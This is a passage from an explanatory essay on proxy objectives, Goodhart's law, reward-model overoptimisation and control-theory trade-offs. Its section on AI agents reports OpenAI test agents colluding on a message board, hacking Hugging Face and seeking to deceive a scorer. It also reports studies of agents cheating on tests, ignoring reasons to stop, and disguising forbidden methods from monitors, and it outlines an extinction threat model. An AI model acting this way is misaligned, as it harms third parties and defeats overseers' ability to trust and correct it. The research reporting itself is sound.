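In the recommender example, the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Theorem 2 describes when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose revenue uses a number of resource units equal to the square of its value, while well-being uses one unit per point and can become negative. If 10 units are available, revenue of 1 leaves 9 for well-being, and the total is 10. Raising revenue to 10 drives well-being to −90 and the total to −80. Raising it to 100 drives well-being to −9,990. The badness of the final state depends on how far well-being can fall.

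The theorem requires that the world cannot keep changing in one direction forever while remaining both possible and acceptable. Formally, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach at least that level must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. If this condition holds and at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push utility below any given level. If the condition does not hold, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

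For example, if each point of revenue or well-being requires one unit of resources, the machine can exchange one for the other indefinitely without changing the total. Diminishing returns rule this out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical requirements are met.

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse when governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. When posts appear in order of date, engagement may be a fair sign that people like what they see. But ranking posts to increase engagement also promotes those that hold people's attention for other reasons.

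Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider a far stronger version. Their "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" is the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would cause human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and it does not predict that anyone will build a machine powerful enough for it to matter. The argument they examine has four steps:

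1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of basic physics.
2. An agent with a flawed goal has a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. People may also resist, which would give the agent a reason to remove them first.
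4. Restrictions would not stop a sufficiently powerful agent. It could act through other people, copy itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something its designers had not foreseen.

Kovarik and his colleagues then ask what a model must contain to test this argument. They compare the argument to a claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves, which nobody can test with a model where the Moon stays still. Likewise, a useful model of extinction must allow the agent to take apart almost anything, include outcomes that represent extinction, and offer at least one way around restrictions. It also must not treat human values as basic variables.

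By that standard, we can learn little about extinction from the recommender model, because well-being is only one of its four numbers and the machine has no restrictions to escape. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met all their conditions would be too complex to solve, so current scientific methods could fail to detect a real danger. That is a good reason not to expect a proof soon, but researchers can test parts of the argument separately, such as whether AI agents get round restrictions in practice.

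### Limiting change and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. One is to forbid the system to change any attribute missing from the proxy. Any rise in the proxy is then a real gain, as long as the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly. In the recommender example, however, diversity and well-being already use 92 of the 100 units at the start. The best use of the other 8 is to set revenue and engagement at 2 each, which is where they already are, so the rule prevents any improvement as well as the harm.

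The other remedy is to revise the objective at intervals. The designers put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy, let the machine make a small change, and check again. They would begin with revenue and engagement and stop when all four attributes reached 5. This works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the revisions, and does not interfere with them. If it might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue.

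Combining the remedies works better. In each round, the designers let the machine trade the attribute with the highest sensitivity against the one with the lowest, while the others stay fixed. From the starting point in the table, the machine first trades revenue against well-being until both equal 5.48, then engagement against diversity until both equal 4.47. Two more rounds bring all four to 5. Over the four rounds, true utility rises from 17.5 to 19.0, 19.9, 19.95 and 20. But the designers have to know the sensitivity of every attribute, including well-being, which they left out of the proxy because they could not measure it.

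To avoid listing every attribute, researchers have tried penalising impact in general. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed subtracting a large penalty from a machine's score if the world became very different from how it would have been without the machine. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several penalties in small simulated worlds and found that the choice of baseline matters a lot.

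If the penalty measures change from the world's starting state, the machine has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway. In one simulation, it takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the penalty instead measures difference from a world that never had the machine, the machine may undo its own good work. In another simulation, it earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break, as it would have without the machine. Krakovna and her colleagues avoided both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by penalising actions that put other states out of reach.

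In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues tested a related penalty in SafeLife, a larger and more complicated game. The penalty discouraged the machine from changing its ability to pursue one other, randomly generated goal. The machine completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects.

But games are much simpler than the real world, where people often want large changes, such as the end of a disease. Almost any action changes countless small details, so an impact penalty has to ignore most of them, and deciding which ones matter again requires listing what people value. A penalty that is too weak permits serious harm, while one that is too strong stops the machine from doing anything. A machine can also avoid only the effects it can predict, so an impact penalty in 1930 would not have prevented the damage to the ozone layer.

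### Growing resources and other people's losses

The model keeps resources fixed, but people often use technology to create more. Synthetic nitrogen, for example, helped farmers feed more than twice as many people per hectare. If the recommender's budget grew from 100 to R, full optimisation of the proxy would give a true utility of √(2R). A budget of 153 would give 17.5, the same as at the start, even with no diversity or well-being.

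So growth can compensate for a bad objective, at least when utility is a simple sum. But a complete objective would have produced a utility of 24.7 from the same 153 units, and the incomplete one achieves only about 71% of the possible utility at any budget. Adding the attributes also implies that enough revenue can make up for a ruined community. If utility were the product of the four attributes, a single zero would keep it at zero no matter how much the budget grew.

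The model also assumes that the missing attributes only use up resources, but in reality they may support the attributes in the proxy. If users leave a website that makes them miserable, revenue falls, so a well-informed machine would protect some well-being to maintain revenue. The gardener in the earlier example would have spared the ladybirds for a similar reason.

A further assumption is that one person wants the sum of all four attributes. In practice the company receives the revenue, while much of the damage to the community falls on others. If the company cares only about revenue and engagement, the machine is doing exactly what the company wants. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) therefore objects to treating such harms as design accidents. One example is Waze, a navigation app that sent traffic down unsuitable streets.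 Residents who did not use the app had no direct way to give it feedback, so some reported road closures and heavy traffic to make it send drivers elsewhere.

In *Rethinking Optimization*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025) propose identifying everyone an optimization affects and including the harms and benefits to them, each weighted, in its objective. For example, a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue might overlook the useful conversations they have there. Where the company has no reason to count such losses, a regulator could use taxes or limits instead.

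The weights need not be exact to help. If the recommender gives diversity and well-being half their true weight, it ends with revenue and engagement at 6.3 and the other two at 3.2. True utility is 19.0, compared with 14.1 when it ignores them. At a quarter of their true weight, true utility is 17.2, slightly worse than at the starting point. A rough weight therefore prevents most of the loss, but only if the system can measure diversity and well-being well enough, because a poor measure of well-being would be another proxy it could exploit.

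### How far to push a flawed proxy

Even a proxy that measures the right thing most of the time can fail if a system optimises it too hard. AI companies often train language models with such a proxy, called a reward model. They ask people to choose between pairs of answers, then train the reward model to predict which answers people prefer.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

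| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is mostly based on quality, but it also includes an irrelevant feature that C has. Reward and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the answers the model normally gives, but the worst answer has the highest reward.

Suppose a company generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With a single answer, average quality is 0.74. With four it rises to 0.84, because B usually loses to A and C rarely appears. With 20 it falls to 0.73, and with 100 to 0.47, because C is almost certain to appear at least once. The proxy is the same in each case, but more optimisation makes its rare mistakes more likely to be selected.

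How soon this happens depends on how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises research that compares how often the error and the true goal take extreme values. If extremely good results are more common than extreme errors, optimising the proxy keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, because a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good result.

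Leo Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in language models in 2022. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges to compare the proxy with a known "true" score. As they trained models to score higher on the proxy, the true score first rose and then levelled off or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the effect of the amount of data. They prove that the average improvement cannot exceed

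σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, and M is the number of comparisons in the data. K is a limit on how far optimisation can move the model from its original behaviour, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1%, 10,000 comparisons allow an improvement of at most 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow 4.5. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum improvement by only 37%. With 10,000 comparisons, increasing K beyond about 5.3 does not raise the maximum.

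The ceiling does not by itself imply that results get worse beyond that point. The researchers also tested the predicted pattern using up to 300,000 comparisons. The pattern explained 97 to 99% of the variation. Like Gao and his colleagues, they used a large reward model instead of people, so the experiment does not test how well that model represents what people want.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed objective would need to be safe for an extremely capable agent. They assume that random behaviour does little harm but most outcomes such an agent could bring about would be terrible. One of their examples is a coding agent that runs a power grid and is rewarded for few outages. It could loosen the safety limits that trigger shutdowns and alter the simulator that tests its code. This would lower the outage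 count but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the agent can reach only some of them. The objective has to contain at least this many bits of information about what its designer wants:

(1/a) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

In this formula, q is the share of outcomes that are safe, v is how often the agent must achieve a safe one, and a is the chance that it can reach any particular outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to reach any particular outcome, and it must achieve a safe one nine times out of ten, then the designer must supply about 5.5 million bits. That is less than a megabyte, which is easy to provide. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe or reachable outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues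 think they are, because describing just one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes.

Their proof also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about the others, but someone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that a similar one would be too. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain huge, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work.

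They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what the designer wants allows some improvement, provided the agent optimises only gently. In the example with three answers, a company would do best to choose from about four. In practice, developers keep a model close to its original behaviour or stop training early, but this also limits how useful the model can become.

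### A controller that moves the error elsewhere

A feedback controller measures an error and acts to reduce it, as cruise control does when a car slows down on a hill. The American engineer Hendrik Bode proved in 1945 that for many controllers, reducing the error from some disturbances increases the error from others.

Engineers describe disturbances by their frequency. A long hill is close to a constant disturbance, while gusts of wind change quickly. The sensitivity function S gives the error that remains with the controller, relative to the error without it:

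S = 1/(1 + L)

L describes what happens to a signal as it passes once round the loop, through the controller and the machine. Suppose L = k/(s + 1)², where s represents frequency and k, the controller's strength, is 8. To find the effect at a frequency of ω radians per second, we replace s with iω, where i is the square root of −1, and take the size of the result. A constant disturbance has a frequency of 0, so L is 8 and the error shrinks to a ninth. At a frequency of 3, or about one cycle every two seconds, the error grows to 1.67 times its original size.

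It grows because the correction arrives late. At a frequency of 3, the delay is about four-tenths of a cycle. By then the disturbance has nearly reversed, so the correction mostly adds to it.

A stronger controller does better against constant disturbances, but its worst case also gets worse:

| Strength k | Constant disturbance shrinks to | Greatest amplification |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/9 | 1.73 times |
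| 24 | 1/25 | 2.65 times |
| 96 | 1/97 | 5 times |

Bode's integral expresses the general trade-off:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must be equal. Halving errors over one range of frequencies therefore means doubling them over an equally wide range, or amplifying them less over a wider one. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another part rise. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for it, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

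### When engineers can escape the trade-off

The equation holds for linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time, if they are stable with and without the controller and L has at least two more poles than zeros. The last condition means roughly that, at high frequencies, the response falls at least as fast as one over the square of the frequency. Most physical systems behave this way because sensors, motors and the machine itself each add some delay.

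With L = 8/(s + 1), which has only one pole and no zeros, the controller would reduce errors at every frequency. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give a similar example, L = (s + 1)/s², in which the reductions outweigh the amplifications by π/2. They show that the balance depends on how much faster the system responds with the controller than without it.

If the system is unstable without control, the amplifications must outweigh the reductions. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) explains this waterbed effect using the example of a balanced stick. A stick one metre long with its weight at the top tips over at a rate of about 3.1 per second, and one a quarter as long tips over at twice that rate. The net amplification is π times this rate, so it also doubles for the shorter stick. This helps to explain why a pencil is harder to balance than a broom.

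Better equipment can sometimes avoid the problem. A heating system with an outdoor thermometer can respond to cold weather before the house cools down. Bode's integral applies only to corrections based on the resulting error, so it does not limit this response. A more accurate indoor thermometer would reduce measurement errors but leave the trade-off in place. A sensor's position can also matter. Someone who watches the top of a stick can balance it more easily than someone who watches a point near the bottom.

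Engineers can also choose which frequencies are amplified, and the amplification does no harm if no disturbances occur at those frequencies. With a faster sensor and motor, they can spread it thinly over a wide range, although the range needed is rarely practical. Digital controllers have a narrower range available, because they take a limited number of measurements per second and cannot respond separately to frequencies above half that rate. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints: The Waterbed Effect in Discrete Time* (2019) shows that the same balance applies to digital controllers.

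Some designs fall outside the theorem. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) argues that a controller for disturbances that nearly repeat can avoid the trade-off by using time delays, which the usual forms of Bode's integral do not cover. The last cycle of such a disturbance is a good guide to the next, so the controller does not have to wait for each new error.

Nobody has shown that dikes and peat meet the conditions of Bode's integral, so we cannot treat the integral as proof of van der Leeuw's claim that the Dutch exchanged frequent floods for rarer dangers.

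### What a complete objective would change

The recommender's final loss disappears if the objective includes all four attributes at their true value. The machine then stops when each equals 5, because going further would lower its score. Making the machine more capable does no harm, since it only reaches the best state faster.

Some people may still lose, because well-being falls from 7.48 to 5 between the starting point and the best state. The designers accept this because they gain more in revenue and engagement, but a member of the community who gets none of the revenue may disagree. A complete objective removes the overall loss, but it does not settle whether some people should be made worse off for the benefit of others.

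An engineer who cares about errors at every frequency still can't reduce them all if Bode's conditions hold. A wider objective helps her decide how much amplification to accept and at which frequencies. For example, she may prefer a controller strength of 8 to one of 96 if disturbances often occur near the frequencies that the stronger controller amplifies. To reduce errors at every frequency, she has to change the equipment, perhaps by adding a sensor that detects the disturbance before it takes effect.

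## AI agents in 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model carries out a task by taking many steps on a computer, such as running commands, editing files or searching for information. Side effects are easier to study in agents than in peat or petrol because researchers can give the same model the same task under different instructions and compare the results. They can also read the reasoning the model writes as it works, though that reasoning may be incomplete or misleading. The main weakness of the evidence is that much of it comes from the companies that build the models.

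### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". The instructions ruled out any other method. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

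METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

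Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of its programs, the specified weakness cannot be used for an attack. The agents soon worked out the correct flags another way, but a published paper about the test had led them to expect a scorer that would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, which OpenAI had never installed, and attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding clues about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

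OpenAI's longer technical report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the facts better, because most of the agents already had their flags.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the systems that process data for Hugging Face and gained full control of at least one machine. They also took passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. At OpenAI itself, they caused an outage in early July and later took over a group of research computers. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was a side effect of trying to get a passing score.

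METR's investigation was independent but limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. The same model had powered some of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

### What would have prevented it

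In a narrow sense, better information would have prevented the attack. An agent told how OpenAI scored the test would have submitted its flag and stopped. But it would still have cheated. If OpenAI had used the stricter scorer, the agents would have had as much reason to attack as before.

A wider objective would have prevented the attack under either scorer. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task and was unethical, then joined in anyway. Others read the same messages and refused; one wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the start of the attack took part.

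OpenAI's training had encouraged this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed part of a training run for the research model and found that its agents had probed systems outside their tasks more and more often.

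Training may also explain why some agents ruined their own chances of passing to gather information for the group, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not do. OpenAI had taught its models to collaborate through an official channel and thinks the habit carried over. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm real systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". An agent's objective can therefore change while it works, a possibility that the mathematical model of a recommender does not include.

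OpenAI did not know about the software flaws that the agents used, but it could have known that many of the tasks were impossible. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents taking the same test and advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier to some of these signs. It also reports that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have triggered an alert more than a day before the break-in.

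OpenAI also faced no unavoidable trade-off, because it could have removed the tasks that no model had ever solved, or monitored the agents, and still measured what its models could do. Control was partly divided, since Hugging Face suffered much of the damage and had no say in the test. But OpenAI also had its own systems to protect, and this did not make it stop.

### Side effects in ordinary tasks

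These agents had instructions to attack software, so the incident is a poor guide to how often agents do damage in everyday work. Several research groups have tried to measure that directly.

In 2023 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues built ToolEmu, in which one language model imitates the tools that another uses, such as email, a bank account or a command line. This lets an agent make dangerous mistakes without hurting anyone. In each of the 144 test cases, the user's request leaves out something important. In one, a user short of disk space asks the agent to remove unnecessary files from system directories, without saying which files the computer needs. An agent based on GPT-4 did something risky in 39% of the cases, and one based on the weaker GPT-3.5 did so in 62%. Adding safety instructions reduced GPT-4's rate to 24%.

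Many of these failures are plain mistakes. A user who wants more disk space still wants the computer to start, so an agent that understood the situation would avoid the harm in order to do the task properly.

In 2025 Erfan Shayegani and colleagues tested nine newer models on 90 tasks on a desktop computer. Each task gave the agent a reason to stop or ask, because the request was ambiguous, contradictory or harmful in context. On average, the models showed a tendency to continue anyway in 81% of the tasks. The researchers chose tasks that were likely to go wrong, so this is not the rate in normal use, where such requests may be rare.

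Also in 2025, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues studied a purer case of pursuing the wrong goal by altering programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions. An agent could then pass the tests only by disobeying the instructions, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version and 54% in another. In the second version, the rate fell to 9% when the researchers let it stop and ask a human for help.

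Impossible tasks had a similar effect in ExploitGym. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping.

### More code to review

Agents that do exactly what their users want can still make work for other people. When a programmer proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, a colleague usually reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. The company supplied the data but took no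 part in the analysis.

The number of pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times its level in early 2025, but not all of that increase came from AI. By comparing developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI raised the number by a factor of about 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects. The company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

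| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. For each of those 100, there were 3.1 by April 2026, making 310, and about 99 of them had no human review, nine times as many. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more code but a smaller share of the total.

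It is less clear whether the code got worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and would not show whether the code was becoming harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms may gain less.

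Completed pull requests were a proxy objective. The count measured how much faster people were writing code, but not how much more code others had to check. The problem was more that the target covered only part of the work than that control was divided, since the company had little reason to ignore its own reviewers. The researchers suggest setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, as well as for output.

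Reviewers elsewhere report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Data from public AI projects are more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI and typically 8.1 percentage points fewer of those with traces. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active people may account for it.

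More AI may not solve the problem of keeping up with code review. Most of the developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) already used AI to help them understand pull requests, but the results do not support the claim that AI review removes the difficulty. The interviews suggest that people turn to AI reviewers because they have too much to review.

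Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity far more than it increased software releases. Some of the extra code may be waiting for review or testing, and some may not have been needed much.

### AI agents that repair AI models

If capable models cause new problems, they may also be able to fix them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten common faults in language models, including lying under pressure, flattering users and cheating on tasks. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

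For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried them on small models, with about half an hour of training each time. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. On each one, it measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

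If a model told the truth in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The program combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, so the agents could not do well by fixing a fault on one benchmark alone. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 4% on another would score 16%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

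The methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always in Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour. But the faults did not disappear. In two of the runs on flattery, for instance, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents also beat 28 experienced researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had proposed ideas. The conditions favoured the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not improve an idea after seeing the results, while the agents' best method came from about 150 attempts.

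Chen and colleagues checked the repairs for only some kinds of new faults. In the main experiments, they rejected any method that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The models could have lost other abilities without anyone noticing. The checks also did not show whether curing one fault made another worse, which they acknowledge can happen.

In a further experiment, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had to reduce all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by writing training examples. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the faults, or that made the model refuse more harmless requests or recognise more often that it was in a test. Several attempts failed because of such side effects. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution scored 65%, compared with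 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the agents had been optimising for the same audit that produced these scores, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive further training.

The repairing agents sometimes cheated too. A monitor, itself a Claude model, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but some had tried to disguise a forbidden method. As far as the researchers could tell, none of the methods they reported came from cheating. They note that agents trying harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

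Agents can work this way only on faults that people already know how to measure. Midgley's refrigerant also passed every test people thought to set in 1930. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much safety research involves vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe model. The ten repairs do not answer this objection, because the researchers deliberately chose faults with good benchmarks.

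### Do more capable models cause fewer side effects?

More capable models probably make fewer mistakes on the same task. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in ToolEmu, and a model that understands which files a computer needs is less likely to delete them.

By contrast, the evidence suggests that more capable agents are more likely to pursue the wrong thing effectively. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible programming tasks. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason. But OpenAI compared the same models with different budgets, and an agent that works for longer has more time to come across a message board. Probing also increased during training, but training rewarded it, so the increase can't be attributed to capability alone.

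The total number of incidents can fall while the damage grows. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks a weak model makes 50 careless mistakes and tries to get round its restrictions 100 times, succeeding once. A stronger model makes 10 careless mistakes and tries 50 times, succeeding 25 times. If incidents are mistakes plus successful attempts, they fall from 51 to 35. A developer who counted only incidents would conclude that the stronger model was safer, even though it got round its restrictions 25 times as often.

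Workplace data can't settle the question yet. He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of three successive Claude models on developers' output, but a made-up release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real dates.

Instructions and the software around a model can make a bigger difference than the choice of model did in any of these comparisons. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their ExploitGym tasks, with and without the instructions and software from its products. In preliminary experiments, adding them could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The result is OpenAI's own, and it may not hold for other tasks. Even a very low rate can be dangerous when thousands of agents share what they find. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face passwords and posted them for the others, and by the next afternoon hundreds of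 agents were taking part in the attack.

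## Is the fault in the intelligence or in the objective?

For each harm, we can ask whether a better-informed optimiser with the same objective would have avoided it, and whether one with the same knowledge but a wider objective would have. Most of the seven cases include several harms, and the answers differ from harm to harm.

| Case | Harm | More knowledge, same objective? | Wider objective, same knowledge? | Explanation |
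|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch peatlands | Sinking land, first settlers | No | No | Ignorance and a narrow objective |
| | Lakes left by peat diggers | No | Only if others follow | Divided control |
| | Faster sinking from the 1960s | No | Yes | Narrow objective |
| Petrol engine | Lead poisoning | No | Yes | Narrow objective |
| | Smog after about 1950 | No | Only if others follow | Divided control |
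| | Carbon dioxide around 1900 | No | No | Unavoidable trade-off |
| Refrigerants | Ozone loss before 1974 | No | No | Ignorance and a narrow objective |
| | Ozone loss after 1974 | No | Only if others follow | Divided control |
| Fertiliser | Wasted nitrogen on Chinese farms | Yes | Partly | Ignorance |
| | Pollution from profitable use | No | Only if others follow | Divided control |
| Energy efficiency | Rebound in energy use | No | Only if others follow | Divided control |
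| Mathematical models | Losses from the recommender | No | Yes | Narrow objective |
| | Errors the controller amplifies | No | No | Unavoidable trade-off |
| AI agents | Break-in at Hugging Face | Yes, by luck | Yes | Narrow objective |
| | Overloaded code reviewers | Perhaps | Yes | Narrow objective |

Several of these entries are disputable. One could list lead under ignorance too, although the committee of 1925 knew that its study was too short. Someone who knew everything about peat and cared about every descendant might have drained the marsh anyway, which would make the first settlers' case a trade-off. More knowledge would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but only because of the scorer OpenAI happened to use.

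Whether a side effect comes from a narrow objective or from divided control depends on whom we count as the optimiser. Smog in Los Angeles was a case of divided control if we count a single motorist, but if we count the state of California, which could make rules for every motorist, smog was something the state's objective had left out.

Counting rows proves little, since one could split the cases differently. But the Chinese farms are the only case where more knowledge alone would clearly have been enough.

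### Blaming the objective

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he discussed programs that had learned to play draughts. Such a program rated each possible move by adding up weighted numbers for pieces gained, mobility and other features. Between games it reviewed its record and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

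Wiener expected armies to train similar machines on war games, because nobody could survive enough real nuclear wars to learn from them. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Similarly, a bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. He concluded that people who use a machine they can't stop in time had better be sure its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

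The condition about stopping in time matters because a wrong objective does little harm if someone notices and corrects it soon enough. Wiener compared the operator of a very fast machine to a patient whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. He added that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. This applies both to the peatlands, where the ground sank too slowly for the first farmers to notice, and to the break-in at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents joined in within about a day.

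In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposed giving machines no fixed objective. A machine would start out uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. Because it might be wrong, it would have a reason to let them switch it off. This is an improvement on a fixed proxy, but behaviour can be poor evidence. For example, motorists bought leaded petrol, which lowered children's IQs, but their purchases did not show that they found this harm acceptable.

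People can also blame the objective for any harm afterwards, because the objective left that harm out. In 1930 Midgley could have adopted the goal of harming nobody, but he would not have known that it ruled out CFCs. So a narrow objective explains a harm only if people at the time could have widened it in a way that helped them avoid the harm.

Even a machine with exactly the objective its owner intended may be dangerous, depending on the owner. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that an obedient and extremely powerful system could do enormous damage in the service of a doomsday cult. He therefore thinks that how much power a system confers is a more basic question than who controls it.

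### Would an intelligent system correct its own goals?

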